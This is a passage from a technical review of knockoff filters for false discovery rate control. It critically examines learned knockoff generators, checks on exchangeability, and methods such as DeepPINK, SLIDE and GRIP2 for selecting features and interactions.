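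The loss grows with the number of features, because the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is usually tiny when there are many features. A separate s for each feature allows larger values, but finding the best ones takes a lot of computation, so Candès and colleagues solve the problem approximately, in blocks. They applied this to 377,749 genetic variants from 4,913 people, 1,917 of whom had Crohn's disease. They first grouped strongly correlated variants and tested one representative of each group, since knockoffs cannot distinguish nearly identical variants. They made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the data.

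### Other feature distributions

If the features are independent of one another, an independent draw from the same distribution is a valid set of knockoffs. For dependent features, Candès and colleagues give a general procedure that draws the knockoffs one at a time. It draws X̃₁ from the distribution of X₁ given all the other features, then X̃₂ from the distribution of X₂ given all the other features and X̃₁. It continues in this way, each time also conditioning on the knockoffs already drawn.

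The recipe produces exact knockoffs for any distribution, but each step requires a new conditional distribution that may be hard to compute. A common shortcut uses the Gaussian formulas to match only the means and covariances. These second-order knockoffs are exact for Gaussian features and approximate for others.

### When the analyst estimates the distribution

In most applications the analyst has to estimate the distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues tested the effect of estimation errors by simulating 800 observations of 1,500 features, with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbors. An estimated covariance matrix with an error of nearly 50% gave almost the same FDR and power as the true matrix. With the raw sample covariance, the knockoffs were exact copies of the features, so the filter selected nothing. The FDR never exceeded the 10% target, which suggested that estimation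 errors reduce power but do not inflate the FDR.

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, proved how large the inflation can be. Let Pⱼ be the true distribution of feature j given the other features, and Qⱼ the estimate from which the analyst constructs the knockoffs. For each feature, define

KLⱼ = Σᵢ log [ Pⱼ(xᵢⱼ) Qⱼ(x̃ᵢⱼ) / ( Qⱼ(xᵢⱼ) Pⱼ(x̃ᵢⱼ) ) ],

where the sum runs over the observations i, and both distributions are conditional on the other features of that observation. KLⱼ compares the observed data with the same data after swapping feature j and its knockoff. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the first arrangement is. If the estimate is exact, the two arrangements are equally likely and KLⱼ is zero. The larger it is, the more clearly the data show which column is the original.

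With the added 1, the filter then satisfies

FDR ≤ min over ε ≥ 0 of { q·e^ε + P(the largest KLⱼ among irrelevant features exceeds ε) }.

If, for example, all irrelevant features have a KLⱼ of at most 0.2 with probability 0.98, then at q = 0.1 the FDR is at most 0.1 × 1.22 + 0.02 ≈ 0.14.

Because KLⱼ is a sum over observations, small errors add up. For example, an irrelevant feature might be independent of the others and equal 1 with probability 0.5, while the analyst's estimate is 0.4. An observation where the feature is 1 and its knockoff is 0 has probability 0.3 and adds log(0.5 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.5)) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The reverse case has probability 0.2 and subtracts the same amount, and equal values add nothing. Over 100 observations, KLⱼ therefore averages about 4. Since e⁴ is about 55, the bound is useless. With an estimate of 0.49, the average is only 0.04, but KLⱼ varies enough that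 the bound at q = 0.1 is still about 0.2, even if this is the only irrelevant feature.

The bound is a worst case because it holds for every importance score and every relation between features and response. Barber and colleagues note that the actual FDR may be much lower, but they also show that no bound this general can be much tighter. An analyst cannot compute KLⱼ without knowing the true distribution. The theorem also assumes that the estimates Qⱼ are fixed, so it does not directly cover estimates from the same dataset.

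The bound depends only on each irrelevant feature's distribution given the other features. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) uses the same fact to show that knockoffs constructed from healthy people alone remain valid for a study that also includes patients. The two groups have different feature distributions overall, but an irrelevant feature has the same distribution given the others in both. Huang and Janson (2019), in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning*, use a different approach to obtain the exact guarantee without full knowledge of the feature distribution.

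### Learned generators

Second-order knockoffs can fail when the features have heavy tails, so several groups have trained neural networks to generate knockoffs. The generator in *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) takes the features and random noise as input. Its training objective penalizes departures from the required covariances, more general differences in distribution after features are swapped with their knockoffs, and high correlations between features and their knockoffs. The last penalty preserves power, since exact copies of the features would avoid the other two penalties.

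KnockoffGAN, from 2019, trains a knockoff generator against a second network. The second network receives features and knockoffs, with some pairs swapped, and is trained to identify the swapped pairs. If it does no better than guessing, it detects no violation of exchangeability. Other methods use autoencoders, which compress the features into a few numbers and reconstruct the features from those numbers.

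None of these methods guarantees exchangeability for a finite sample, so the analyst has to check the result. There are 2ᵖ possible swaps of p features, so *Deep Knockoffs* compares distributions for only two, one that swaps all features and one that swaps a random subset. It uses the results to compare generators with each other, since exact knockoffs may be unattainable.

### Testing knockoffs with a classifier

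Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *When knockoffs fail*, propose a simpler check, which is to train a classifier to tell the original observations from the knockoff observations and measure its accuracy on held-out data. If the knockoffs are exchangeable, the two groups have the same distribution and the accuracy should be near 0.5.

They simulated Gaussian features on a three-dimensional grid, smoothed to resemble brain scans, with as many observations as features. Above about 100 features, the classifier could recognize the output of both Deep Knockoffs and an autoencoder. Gaussian knockoffs did better, keeping the classifier's accuracy to at most 0.6. But when smoothing made the correlations stronger than is typical of brain scans, Gaussian knockoffs also failed the test, and their FDR rose well above the target. Since the features were Gaussian, the failure came from errors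 in the estimated covariance matrix.

Blain and colleagues then used real brain scans, with 1,556 samples of 1,000 brain regions, and simulated the response so they knew which regions were relevant. The classifier recognized Gaussian knockoffs with an average accuracy of 0.95 over 42 combinations of tasks. All five selection methods they tried produced too many false discoveries with these knockoffs.

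Their remedy is to predict each feature from the others with a lasso, then add a prediction error taken from a randomly chosen observation. With these knockoffs, the classifier's accuracy was 0.51, and the methods controlled their errors again. The fast version ignores the knockoffs already drawn, so it is approximate. If it shuffles the errors independently, two features with a correlation of 0.8 would get knockoffs with a correlation of about 0.51 with each other. But in the simulations with many features, it performed almost as well as the full sequential version.

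These results conflict with the earlier suggestion that estimation errors only reduce power. Blain and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak correlations in the earlier simulations. Candès and colleagues also controlled the FDR with real genetic data, which are strongly correlated, but they first grouped the most similar variants. Together, the experiments suggest that strong correlations are the main danger when the analyst must estimate the distribution.

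Invalid knockoffs can still give a classifier score near 0.5, because the test ignores which knockoff belongs to which observation. Blain and colleagues took valid knockoffs and shuffled half of the pairings between knockoffs and observations. This left the classifier's task unchanged, but the filter no longer controlled the FDR at its 5% target. They therefore add a second check, which finds the assignment of knockoff rows to original rows that makes the matched rows most similar overall. If this assignment differs from the actual pairing, the knockoffs are not exchangeable. Passing both checks is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

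### DiffKnock

*DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) generates knockoffs with a diffusion model, in which a network is trained to remove noise from observations of the features. The network generates a knockoff by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in up to 1,000 steps. A final step adjusts each knockoff so that its values have the same distribution as those of the original feature.

The generator in this design never receives the observation that the knockoff is supposed to match, so it produces new, independent observations from roughly the same population. These are valid knockoffs only if the features are independent of one another. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, each should also have a correlation of 0.8 with the other's knockoff, but here that correlation is zero. Shuffled copies of the features have the same flaw, which is why they failed as controls in the linear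 case.

Ge and Lu's theorem on approximate exchangeability proves only that each knockoff has the same individual distribution as its original. Their bound on the FDR measures the departure from exchangeability by swapping all features at once. An independent copy of the features shows no departure under that swap, only when some features are swapped and others are not.

Their simulations nevertheless show reasonable error control. They used 1,000 samples of 50 genes, five of them relevant, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 within blocks and a target FDR of q = 0.2. When the response combined several nonlinear functions, a score based on the network's gradients had almost full power for strong effects, with an FDR below 0.05. In another setting, scores based on the network's weights had less than 40% power, and the FDR reached 0.3 at some effect sizes. With 20 samples per gene and strong effects,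 a network can often separate relevant genes from irrelevant ones that are correlated with them, so the flaw in the knockoffs may have little effect. The network loses this advantage when there are many features and few samples.

Ge and Lu also analyzed gene activity in mouse immune cells, setting aside half the cells to preselect genes. With 50 preselected genes, DiffKnock selected the inflammation gene Ccl3 in 92 of 100 repetitions using the weights and in 87 using the gradients. With 500 genes and 228 training cells, the gradient version selected no gene more than three times. These frequencies measure stability, but the FDR is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the relevant genes.

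## Pairwise interactions in additive regression

The filters described so far select single features. To select interactions in a regression, an analyst can add a column for each product xᵢxⱼ and treat it as another feature. With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 products, so 1,000 features give 499,500. In *The Kernel Interaction Trick*, Agrawal, Trippe and colleagues (2019) developed a Bayesian method for such models. They called the knockoff filter promising, but noted that nobody had evaluated it for interactions in theory or in experiments. The main difficulty is constructing knockoffs for the product columns.

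### Knockoffs for product columns

Using the product of knockoffs X̃₁X̃₂ as the control for X₁X₂ can fail when features are correlated. Suppose three Gaussian features have mean 0 and variance 1, X₂ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.8, and X₁ is independent of both. If the response is X₁X₃ plus noise, X₁X₂ is a false interaction, but it has a correlation of 0.8 with the true one. A valid knockoff of X₁X₂ would have the same correlation with X₁X₃. But the best knockoff of X₁ is an independent draw, so X̃₁X̃₂ has zero correlation with X₁X₃ and cannot pick up the part of the true interaction's effect that X₁X₂ can. Shuffled copies of single features fail as controls for the same reason.

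The analyst could instead construct a new knockoff for the product column. If the regression also contains X₁ and X₂, however, this knockoff must equal X₁X₂ in every observation. Exchangeability requires the product column to still equal X₁X₂ after swapping only that column with its knockoff. An exact copy always ties with its original, so the filter can never select the product. Every product is also irrelevant under the model-X definition, because it adds no information about the response once X₁ and X₂ are known.

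The filter for linear regression avoids this problem because it treats the columns as fixed and tests only whether their coefficients are zero. The proof by Barber and Candès also covers product columns, provided that the response is a linear combination of the columns plus Gaussian noise. But the basic construction needs at least twice as many observations as columns. That means at least 930 observations for 30 features and their 435 products, and at least 10,100 for 100 features and their products.

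### A method for environmental mixtures

Samanta and Antonelli (2021), in *Estimation and false discovery control for the analysis of environmental mixtures*, use knockoffs to find pollutants that interact in their effects on health. This is hard because, as *Benchmarking Statistical Methods for Environmental Chemical Mixtures* (2026) notes, pollutants are often strongly correlated, and their effects are often nonlinear and smaller than those of demographic factors.

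Samanta and Antonelli's model sums one function for each exposure, one function for each pair of exposures, and linear terms for covariates such as age. They represent each single-exposure function by k polynomial columns and each pair function by the k² products of those columns. With k = 2, for example, x₁ has the columns x₁ and x₁², and the pair x₁ and x₂ has the columns x₁x₂, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₁²x₂². They remove from each pair column the part that the columns of the two single exposures can explain, so that main effects do not appear as interactions.

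The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the participants into two parts.
2. In the first part, construct knockoffs for all columns and fit a group lasso to the originals and knockoffs. This version of the lasso sets all the coefficients in a group to zero together. Each exposure forms one group, and so does each pair.
3. For each pair, compute W = ‖β̂‖ − ‖β̃‖, where β̂ contains the coefficients of the pair's original columns, β̃ contains those of its knockoff columns, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.
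4. Select the pairs whose W reaches a threshold, and select single exposures in the same way.
5. Fit an ordinary regression with the selected terms to the second part of the data, and compute confidence intervals.

If a pair has original coefficients of 0.3, 0.4, 0 and 0, and its only nonzero knockoff coefficient is 0.1, then W = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Each pair has its own control, whereas Chen and colleagues' method, Diamond, estimates the number of false pairs from all the pairs that contain a knockoff.

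Samanta and Antonelli split the data because confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when the same data also select the model. The split plays no part in controlling the FDR. They call this version K-Split and also test K-Full, which uses all the data for both selection and estimation.

### When the method controls the FDR

Samanta and Antonelli require W to be distributed symmetrically about zero for a pair that does not interact, and to be large and positive for a pair that does. The second property matters only for power.

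Symmetry alone does not guarantee the coin-flip property used in the FDR proof, which also requires the signs of non-interacting pairs to be independent of one another. If these pairs always shared the same sign, each W could still be symmetric. But half the time all these signs would be positive, and the filter would have no negative values from which to estimate the number of false selections.

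Exchangeable knockoffs would provide the full coin-flip property. But the columns of two single exposures determine all the columns of their pair, even after main effects are removed. Only exact copies of the pair columns can therefore be exchangeable with them, however well the analyst knows the distribution of the exposures, so the model-X theorem does not cover useful knockoffs for these columns. Samanta and Antonelli write that their main assumption is a correct distribution for the exposures and covariates, and that the method needs no assumptions about how the response depends on them. A guarantee based on the linear filter would require the additive model to be correct, which is the assumption they hoped to avoid. The evidence for error control therefore comes mainly from their simulations.

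### The less conservative threshold

Samanta and Antonelli use the threshold without the added 1 because they found the version with it overly conservative. Even with valid knockoffs, the threshold they use controls only the modified FDR.

The stricter threshold performs poorly in their main simulation because there are only two true interactions. At q = 0.2, the filter with the added 1 selects either no pairs or at least five, so when it selects any, at least 60% of them are false. To keep the FDR at 0.2 or below, it must select nothing in at least two thirds of the datasets, so its power is at most one third.

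The looser threshold can select one or two pairs. But a procedure that always returned a single false pair would also meet the target, with a modified FDR of 1/(1 + 5) ≈ 0.17.

### Simulations with two interactions

In the main simulation, the response was 2.5x₁x₄² + 1.8x₂x₃ plus main effects of three other exposures, a covariate effect and noise with variance 1. The exposures were Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbors. Samanta and Antonelli simulated 200, 500 and 1,000 observations of 10 exposures and set the target false discovery rate at q = 0.2.

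They compared the knockoff methods with three others. The first is the debiased lasso, which they also adapted to this problem. It corrects the lasso coefficients so that they are approximately Gaussian, which gives a p-value for each pair. Their cut-off rule for these p-values is equivalent to Benjamini-Hochberg. The other two, HiGlasso (a penalized regression) and NLinteraction (a Bayesian method), are not designed to control the FDR.

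| Method | FDR for interactions | Power for interactions |
|---|---|---|
| K-Split and K-Full | slightly above 0.2 with 200 and 500 observations | much higher than HiGlasso |
| Debiased lasso | controlled, except with 200 observations | much higher than HiGlasso |
| HiGlasso | slightly above 0.2 | low |
| NLinteraction | close to 0 | 1 at every sample size |

NLinteraction found both interactions every time with almost no false ones, and it did so again with 20 exposures. The knockoff methods were better than NLinteraction at detecting single exposures with weak effects, but not at detecting interactions.

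The other simulated responses contained no interactions, and Samanta and Antonelli report only the error rates for exposures in these simulations. Error rates for pairs would have been informative because every selected pair is false here, which is the worst case for the threshold without the added 1.

Controlling the FDR for pairs also does not control it for the exposures in those pairs. Samanta and Antonelli give an example in which four exposures all interact with one another, making six true pairs. If a procedure selects these six and a false pair of two irrelevant exposures, the false discovery proportion is 1/7 for pairs but 2/6 for exposures. This effect is limited because each false pair can add at most two irrelevant exposures. In the simulations with 10 exposures, the FDR for exposures stayed below 0.2.

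### Pollutants and telomere length

Samanta and Antonelli applied the methods to data from a 2001–2002 US health survey, covering 1,003 people and 18 pollutants (11 PCBs, 3 dioxins and 4 furans). The response was the length of telomeres (the protective segments at the ends of chromosomes) in white blood cells. They adjusted for 11 covariates, including age, smoking (measured by cotinine) and blood cell counts.

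| Method | Selected exposures | Selected interactions |
|---|---|---|
| K-Full | 5 | PCB 99 with dioxin 2, dioxin 1 with dioxin 2 |
| K-Split | 3 | PCB 99 with dioxin 2 |
| Debiased lasso | 1 | none |
| NLinteraction | 1 | none |
| HiGlasso | 13 | none |

In the fitted model, telomeres were longest when PCB 99 and dioxin 2 were both very high or both very low. For the two dioxins, telomeres were longest when one was high and the other low.

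The two interactions are candidates for further study, with no reliable estimate of the chance that they are false. Samanta and Antonelli argue that FDR control increases confidence in them, but the threshold with the added 1 would have selected neither, and the modified FDR allows a list this short to be entirely false. K-Split does not independently confirm them, because K-Full also used its data. NLinteraction, which never missed an interaction in the simulations, found none here.

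### SLIDE

*SLIDE* (Rahimikollu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) looks for interactions between latent factors, which are unobserved quantities that summarize groups of correlated features, such as genes that are active together. This reduces the number of candidate interactions, but an interaction between two factors does not show which individual genes interact.

SLIDE first estimates the factors without using the response. It then divides them into sets, applies the knockoff filter to each set, pools the selected factors and applies the filter again. It repeats this process and keeps the factors that the filter selects often enough. Finally, it multiplies each of these "standalone" factors by every other factor and applies knockoffs to the products. SLIDE never tests the product of two factors that both failed the earlier selection, so it misses interactions between factors that have no detectable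 effect of their own.

The method uses the knockoffs and W statistic of the linear filter, and its hypotheses concern regression coefficients. The earlier runs test whether a factor's coefficient is zero. The last step tests whether a product's coefficient is zero, but only for products that include a standalone factor. The regression in this step contains the standalone factor and its products, but not the other factors on their own. A product could therefore stand in for a main effect that the earlier steps missed.

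Rahimikollu and colleagues describe the FDR control as rigorous, but in their analyses the target of 0.1 applies to each run of the filter, which does not guarantee the same rate for the final list. Suppose that every run selects the same nine relevant factors and one of four irrelevant factors, each in a quarter of the runs. The false discovery proportion is 0.1 in each run. If SLIDE keeps every factor selected in at least 20% of the runs, a setting used in two of the analyses, the final list contains all nine relevant and all four irrelevant factors, for a false discovery proportion of 0.31.

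The published results also show that SLIDE does not use the added 1. In an analysis of proteins in mouse spleens, it selected two standalone factors out of nine at a target of 0.1. With the added 1, the filter would have had to select at least ten. So each run can control at most the modified FDR.

Another analysis concerned the severity of systemic sclerosis, an autoimmune disease, in 24 patients. From 804 gene activity measurements, SLIDE estimated 120 factors and selected five standalone factors and four that interact with them. There are 585 possible pairs that include at least one of the five standalone factors. SLIDE applied knockoffs to sets of up to 100 factors, but the theorem for the linear filter does not cover this analysis because it requires at least as many observations as columns.

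The paper's simulations measure prediction error, not whether the method controls the FDR in practice. Rahimikollu and colleagues simulated 100 factors, of which two were standalone and five interacting, and SLIDE predicted the response better than four other methods. In the real datasets, predictions got worse when the researchers replaced the interacting factors with randomly chosen ones. This suggests that the selected interactions are useful as a group, but some could still be false.

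### Polynomial terms in other settings

In *Interpretable Feature Interaction via Statistical Self-supervised Learning on Tabular Data*, Zhang and Xiong (2025) select products and other polynomial terms without a measured response. They use kernel principal components, which are nonlinear summaries of the features, as the response instead. The selected products therefore describe how the features vary together, not how they jointly affect an outcome.

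*Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs* (Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara, 2026) uses knockoffs to find the terms of an unknown differential equation. The candidates include products such as u·uₓ, where u is a measured quantity and uₓ is its rate of change in space. Each candidate term has its own column in the regression, and each entry in that column is a weighted integral of the term over a small region. This largely avoids the exact-copy problem, because the integrals of u and uₓ do not generally determine the integral of their product.

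The method recovered all five test equations exactly, three of them from data with 50% added noise. But after the knockoff filter, two further selection stages with no FDR guarantee refined the list. Thanasutives and colleagues also report the false discovery proportion of a single final list for each equation, so these results do not measure the FDR of the knockoff stage.

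## DeepPINK, a neural network that compares features with their knockoffs

The model-X theorem holds for scores from any model that treats features and knockoffs alike, so the model can be a neural network. In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) first gave an ordinary network all p features and their p knockoffs as inputs. When responses were nonlinear or there were many features, this network found few, and sometimes none, of the relevant features. They then added a layer that directly compares each feature with its own knockoff.

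### The pairwise-coupling layer

The first layer of DeepPINK has one unit per feature. Unit j computes

Fⱼ = zⱼxⱼ + z̃ⱼx̃ⱼ,

where xⱼ is the feature, x̃ⱼ is its knockoff, and zⱼ and z̃ⱼ are two weights that start at the same value. The rest of the network receives only the p sums. If the feature predicts the response better than its knockoff does, training tends to make zⱼ larger than z̃ⱼ in absolute value. If the feature is irrelevant, neither weight has an advantage. DeepROCK later used the same layer to score pairs.

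The sums enter a network with two hidden layers of p units each. These units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Lu and colleagues train all the weights together to minimize the squared prediction error, with a penalty that shrinks the weights in the layers after the coupling layer.

### From weights to a knockoff statistic

After training, DeepPINK combines the weights into an importance score. Let u contain the p weights that connect the coupling units to the rest of the network, let A and B be the p × p weight matrices of the hidden layers, and let c contain the p output weights. Then

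wⱼ = uⱼ × (ABc)ⱼ

multiplies the weights along each path from unit j to the output and adds up the results. The scores and the knockoff statistic are

Zⱼ = zⱼwⱼ, Z̃ⱼ = z̃ⱼwⱼ, and Wⱼ = Zⱼ² − Z̃ⱼ² = wⱼ²(zⱼ² − z̃ⱼ²).

For example, if zⱼ = 0.9, z̃ⱼ = 0.3 and wⱼ = 2, the scores are 1.8 and 0.6, and Wⱼ = 3.24 − 0.36 = 2.88. The coupling weights zⱼ and z̃ⱼ determine the sign of Wⱼ, and wⱼ affects only its size. The usual knockoff filter selects features with a large positive Wⱼ.

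The formula for wⱼ ignores the ReLU functions, so it can miss a relevant feature. A network can represent |F₁| as ReLU(F₁) + ReLU(−F₁). The two paths have weights of 1 and −1, which cancel, so w₁ = 0 even though the output depends on x₁. A feature with the same effect at positive and negative values can therefore get a W near zero.

Derivatives avoid this cancellation. Ge and Lu use a similar coupling layer in DiffKnock, with both weights divided by |zⱼ| + |z̃ⱼ|. One of their statistics is the average absolute derivative of the prediction error with respect to the feature, minus the same average for the knockoff. Both inputs act only through Fⱼ, so these averages are proportional to |zⱼ| and |z̃ⱼ|. For the same trained network, this statistic and the weight-based one therefore differ only in size, not in sign, when neither is zero. This may help explain its high power in their simulation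 with several nonlinear functions.

### The symmetry that training must have

For the theorem to apply, swapping the columns of a feature and its knockoff must reverse the sign of that feature's W and leave every other W unchanged. To see why DeepPINK meets this condition, suppose we train it twice with the same random seed, and swap the columns of feature j and its knockoff before the second run.

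Because zⱼ and z̃ⱼ start equal, both runs begin with the same predictions. In the second run, the gradient for zⱼ is the one that z̃ⱼ had in the first, and vice versa. The optimizer applies the same rule to both weights, so after one step their values are swapped relative to the first run, and all other weights are the same in both runs. The predictions are therefore still identical, and the same argument applies to every later step. At the end of training, the values of zⱼ and z̃ⱼ are swapped and wⱼ is the same in both runs, so only the sign of Wⱼ differs.

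The argument assumes that the architecture, starting weights, penalty and optimizer all treat a feature and its knockoff alike. An ordinary network with 2p inputs usually starts with different random weights for the two, so the runs would not match exactly. But the proof requires only that the sign of an irrelevant feature's W be a fair coin flip, and this still holds if both sets of starting weights come from the same distribution, independently of the data.

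Choices made during training must also preserve the symmetry. It is safe to stop when the error on held-out data levels off, because swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves that error unchanged. Training with several seeds and keeping the longest list breaks the symmetry, because the length of the list depends on the signs of the W's.

Some plausible scores fail the requirement. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the example of a score that measures how much a model's performance drops when the knockoff of feature j replaces the original. If the model's other inputs are all original features, swapping another feature k with its knockoff changes the model, and so can change the score of feature j.

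Luo (2026), in *SelectPFN*, proves that randomly ordering the columns can enforce the symmetry for any network. SelectPFN is a network pretrained on simulated datasets that estimates the probability that each column of a new dataset is relevant. Its design ignores column order, but rounding errors still caused deviations of about 0.007 from exact symmetry. Luo therefore shuffles the 2p columns at random before each analysis and matches the scores to the original columns afterwards. Swapping an irrelevant feature with its knockoff then has the same effect as drawing a different, equally likely shuffle.

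DeepPINK requires the two columns in each pair to be identified, so shuffling all the columns would not work. Tossing a coin for each pair to decide which column comes first would give the same guarantee.

### Why a poor fit costs only power

The symmetry argument does not depend on how well the network fits the data. In an untrained DeepPINK, zⱼ equals z̃ⱼ for every feature, so every W is zero and the filter selects nothing. If the network memorizes noise, irrelevant features can get W's of large magnitude, but about half of these are negative. The negative ones raise the filter's estimate of the false discovery proportion, which leads to a higher threshold or an empty list. If the network fails to learn a relevant feature's effect, its W is small or has an arbitrary sign, and the filter is likely to miss it.

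All of this assumes exact knockoffs. With inexact ones, an irrelevant feature may tend to score higher than its knockoff, and how often this happens can depend on the network.

### Simulations in the DeepPINK paper

Lu and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations of between 50 and 3,000 Gaussian features. The linear response had 30 relevant features with coefficients of 1.5 or −1.5. The nonlinear response was half the cube of a weighted sum of 10 relevant features. They added noise with variance 1 to both responses, set q = 0.2, and used the threshold with the added 1. Each cell of the table gives the FDR, then the power.

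| Features | DeepPINK, linear | DeepPINK, nonlinear | Ordinary network, linear | Ordinary network, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.046 / 1.00 | 0.13 / 0.98 | 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.022 / 0.97 | 0.022 / 1.00 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 / 0.97 | 0.065 / 1.00 | 0.007 / 0.40 | 0.037 / 0.16 |
| 3,000 | 0.046 / 0.97 | 0.051 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 0.43 | 0.046 / 0.31 |

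Across all 22 settings, DeepPINK's FDR was at most 0.13 and its power at least 0.95. Random forests had a power of 0.45 to 0.65 for the linear response and at most 0.18 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear response cubes the sum, so the ten relevant features also interact, but DeepPINK returns only the features, not the interacting pairs.

Lu and colleagues write that the ordinary network controlled the FDR, but its FDR reached 0.29 with 400 features and 0.21 with 2,500. They estimated the feature distribution from the data and ran only 20 repetitions per setting, so either inexact knockoffs or chance could explain the excess.

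The simulated conditions were favorable for DeepPINK. Each feature had a correlation of about −0.4 with its immediate neighbors and none with the others. In the linear simulations, the variance of the signal was about 110 times that of the noise. The nonlinear simulations did not test the cancellation problem, because the response always rose or always fell as a relevant feature increased.

### HIV and gut bacteria

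Lu and colleagues also analyzed the HIV drug resistance data at q = 0.2 and checked the selected mutations against the same list of treatment-associated mutations. For the drug APV, DeepPINK selected 18 mutations, all on the list. DeepPINK matched or exceeded the power of Barber and Candès's linear filter for nine of 13 drugs, with a similar false discovery proportion.

The second dataset covers 98 healthy volunteers, with 214 nutrients and 87 groups of gut bacteria as features and body mass index as the response. DeepPINK selected eight nutrients and eight groups of bacteria. Three of these groups were among the four that an earlier lasso analysis had found, and Lu and colleagues cite published support for all 16 selections. Such support is weak evidence of error control, because for many nutrients one can find a study linking them to body weight. The network's two hidden layers alone would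 have about 180,000 weights, fitted to data from only 98 people.

The theorem does not strictly apply to either analysis, because DeepPINK generated Gaussian knockoffs from an estimated distribution, and the HIV features are zeros and ones, which are not Gaussian. In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews, one reviewer raised the general problem that there might be no guarantee of robustness to errors in the estimate. The reviewer also asked whether DeepPINK selects features for the original network or for the modified one. Under the model-X definition, relevance is a property of the data, so DeepPINK does not select features for either network.

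### GRIP2 and strongly correlated features

Later methods keep the knockoff filter but change how the network scores features. Like DeepPINK, the ones described here all select single features, not pairs.

In *GRIP2*, from February 2026, Zou and Tian return to an ordinary network with 2p inputs. They measure the importance of an input by the length of its vector of first-layer weights, ‖vⱼ‖, and add the penalty

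λ Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖ᵃ

to the prediction error. A larger λ removes more inputs, and a smaller a makes correlated inputs compete more strongly. With a single fixed penalty, which of several correlated features survives can be arbitrary. GRIP2 therefore draws new values of λ and a every 25 or 50 training steps, records the lengths just before each change, and averages them over the whole run. W is the average for the feature minus the average for its knockoff. A relevant feature should remain active under many different penalties.

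Zou and Tian simulated 20,000 observations of 500 features, 100 of them relevant. They placed irrelevant features on both sides of each relevant one and made the signal's variance a fifth of the noise's. The knockoffs were exact, and every method controlled the FDR. But when neighboring features had a correlation of 0.8, DeepPINK had almost no power, and GRIP2 had the most. Averaging the scores over several random seeds did little to help the other methods.

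Another experiment used real smartphone sensor data with a simulated response and approximate knockoffs. DeepPINK and a lasso statistic often exceeded the target FDR, while GRIP2 stayed below it. All the methods generated knockoffs the same way, so the choice of score can affect the FDR when the knockoffs are approximate.

Their third test used the HIV data for seven drugs at q = 0.05. They repeated the analysis 50 times per drug with new knockoffs and new random seeds, and measured stability as the average overlap between two lists of selections (the number in both lists divided by the number in at least one). The comparison included a score based on the network's derivatives and one based on SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features according to their contributions.

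| Method | Power | Share of selections not on the mutation list | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 0.222 | 0.043 | 0.533 |
| Lasso | 0.191 | 0.037 | 0.514 |
| SHAP | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.729 |
| Derivatives | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.961 |
| DeepPINK | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

DeepPINK has perfect stability because it never selected anything, and two empty lists count as identical. This is consistent with its 18 selections for APV in 2018, because at q = 0.05 the filter with the added 1 must select at least 20 features or none.

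GRIP2's lead over the lasso is small, and neither knockoff theorem applies to its result. Zou and Tian used the linear filter's knockoffs, which preserve only inner products, while a neural network's scores generally depend on the individual rows of the data. The network also had only one hidden unit, so the experiment barely tested deep learning.

The SHAP score comes from *Knockoff-ML* (Wang, Li and Yang, 2025), which used it with tree-based models. In the paper's simulations, the score had high power and controlled the FDR. Wang and colleagues also applied it to 50,591 intensive care patients at q = 0.1. Five models each selected between 15 and 19 of 88 variables as predictors of death within seven days, and the paper kept the 18 that at least three models had selected. The FDR guarantee for each model's list does not carry over to this combined list.

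### Network filters from June 2026

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the lasso statistic of 2015 to networks. They train the network at many values of a penalty λ and record, for each weight, the largest λ at which it is not zero. They propose three filters:

- The one-layer filter adds up these values over all first-layer weights of an input. W has the size of the larger of the two sums, for the feature and its knockoff, and is positive if the feature's sum is larger.
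- The multiple-layers filter multiplies each sum by the input's path weight, which it computes as DeepPINK does but without a coupling layer. W is the difference between the squared results.
- The aggregation filter repeats the training, usually ten times, and keeps the features that one or both of the other filters select often enough.

All three use the threshold without the added 1, so even with exact knockoffs a single run controls only the modified FDR. The vote is not guaranteed to control either the FDR or the modified FDR.

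Liao and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated dataset with 100 Gaussian features, 33 of them relevant, at q = 0.1. The aggregation filter that combines both scores selected 32 relevant features and no false ones. DeepPINK selected three features, two of them false, giving a false discovery proportion of 0.67 and a power of 0.03. With the added 1, which Lu and colleagues used in their simulations, DeepPINK would have selected nothing, because three features are too few at q = 0.1. The false discovery proportion on a single dataset is also weak evidence about the FDR.

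The new filters did worse with skewed features. In one setting with 25 gamma-distributed features, 10 of them relevant, the one-layer filter had an FDR of 0.28 at a target of 0.1. Liao and colleagues attribute such failures to knockoffs that match only the covariances, and they do not claim exact FDR control. But if the simulated features were independent, as they say, they could easily have made exact knockoffs by drawing new samples from the same distribution.

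Their supplementary tables also contain errors. Some settings list 150 or even 200 relevant features out of 150, which leaves no irrelevant features to select, yet the tables report FDRs above zero for these settings.

On a real dataset of 569 breast tissue samples with 30 measurements each, a classifier using the seven features selected by the aggregated one-layer filter was 98.25% accurate, compared with 95.61% for one using the two features selected by DeepPINK. Accuracy does not measure how many selections are false, since an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one can also improve predictions.

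## Counting false pairs, and why the single-feature proof does not cover them

A network trained on p features and their p knockoffs gives an interaction score for every pair of its 2p inputs. With 30 features, there are 435 original pairs (two original features), 870 mixed pairs (one feature and the knockoff of another) and 435 double-knockoff pairs. DeepROCK and Diamond leave out the 30 pairs that join a feature to its own knockoff.

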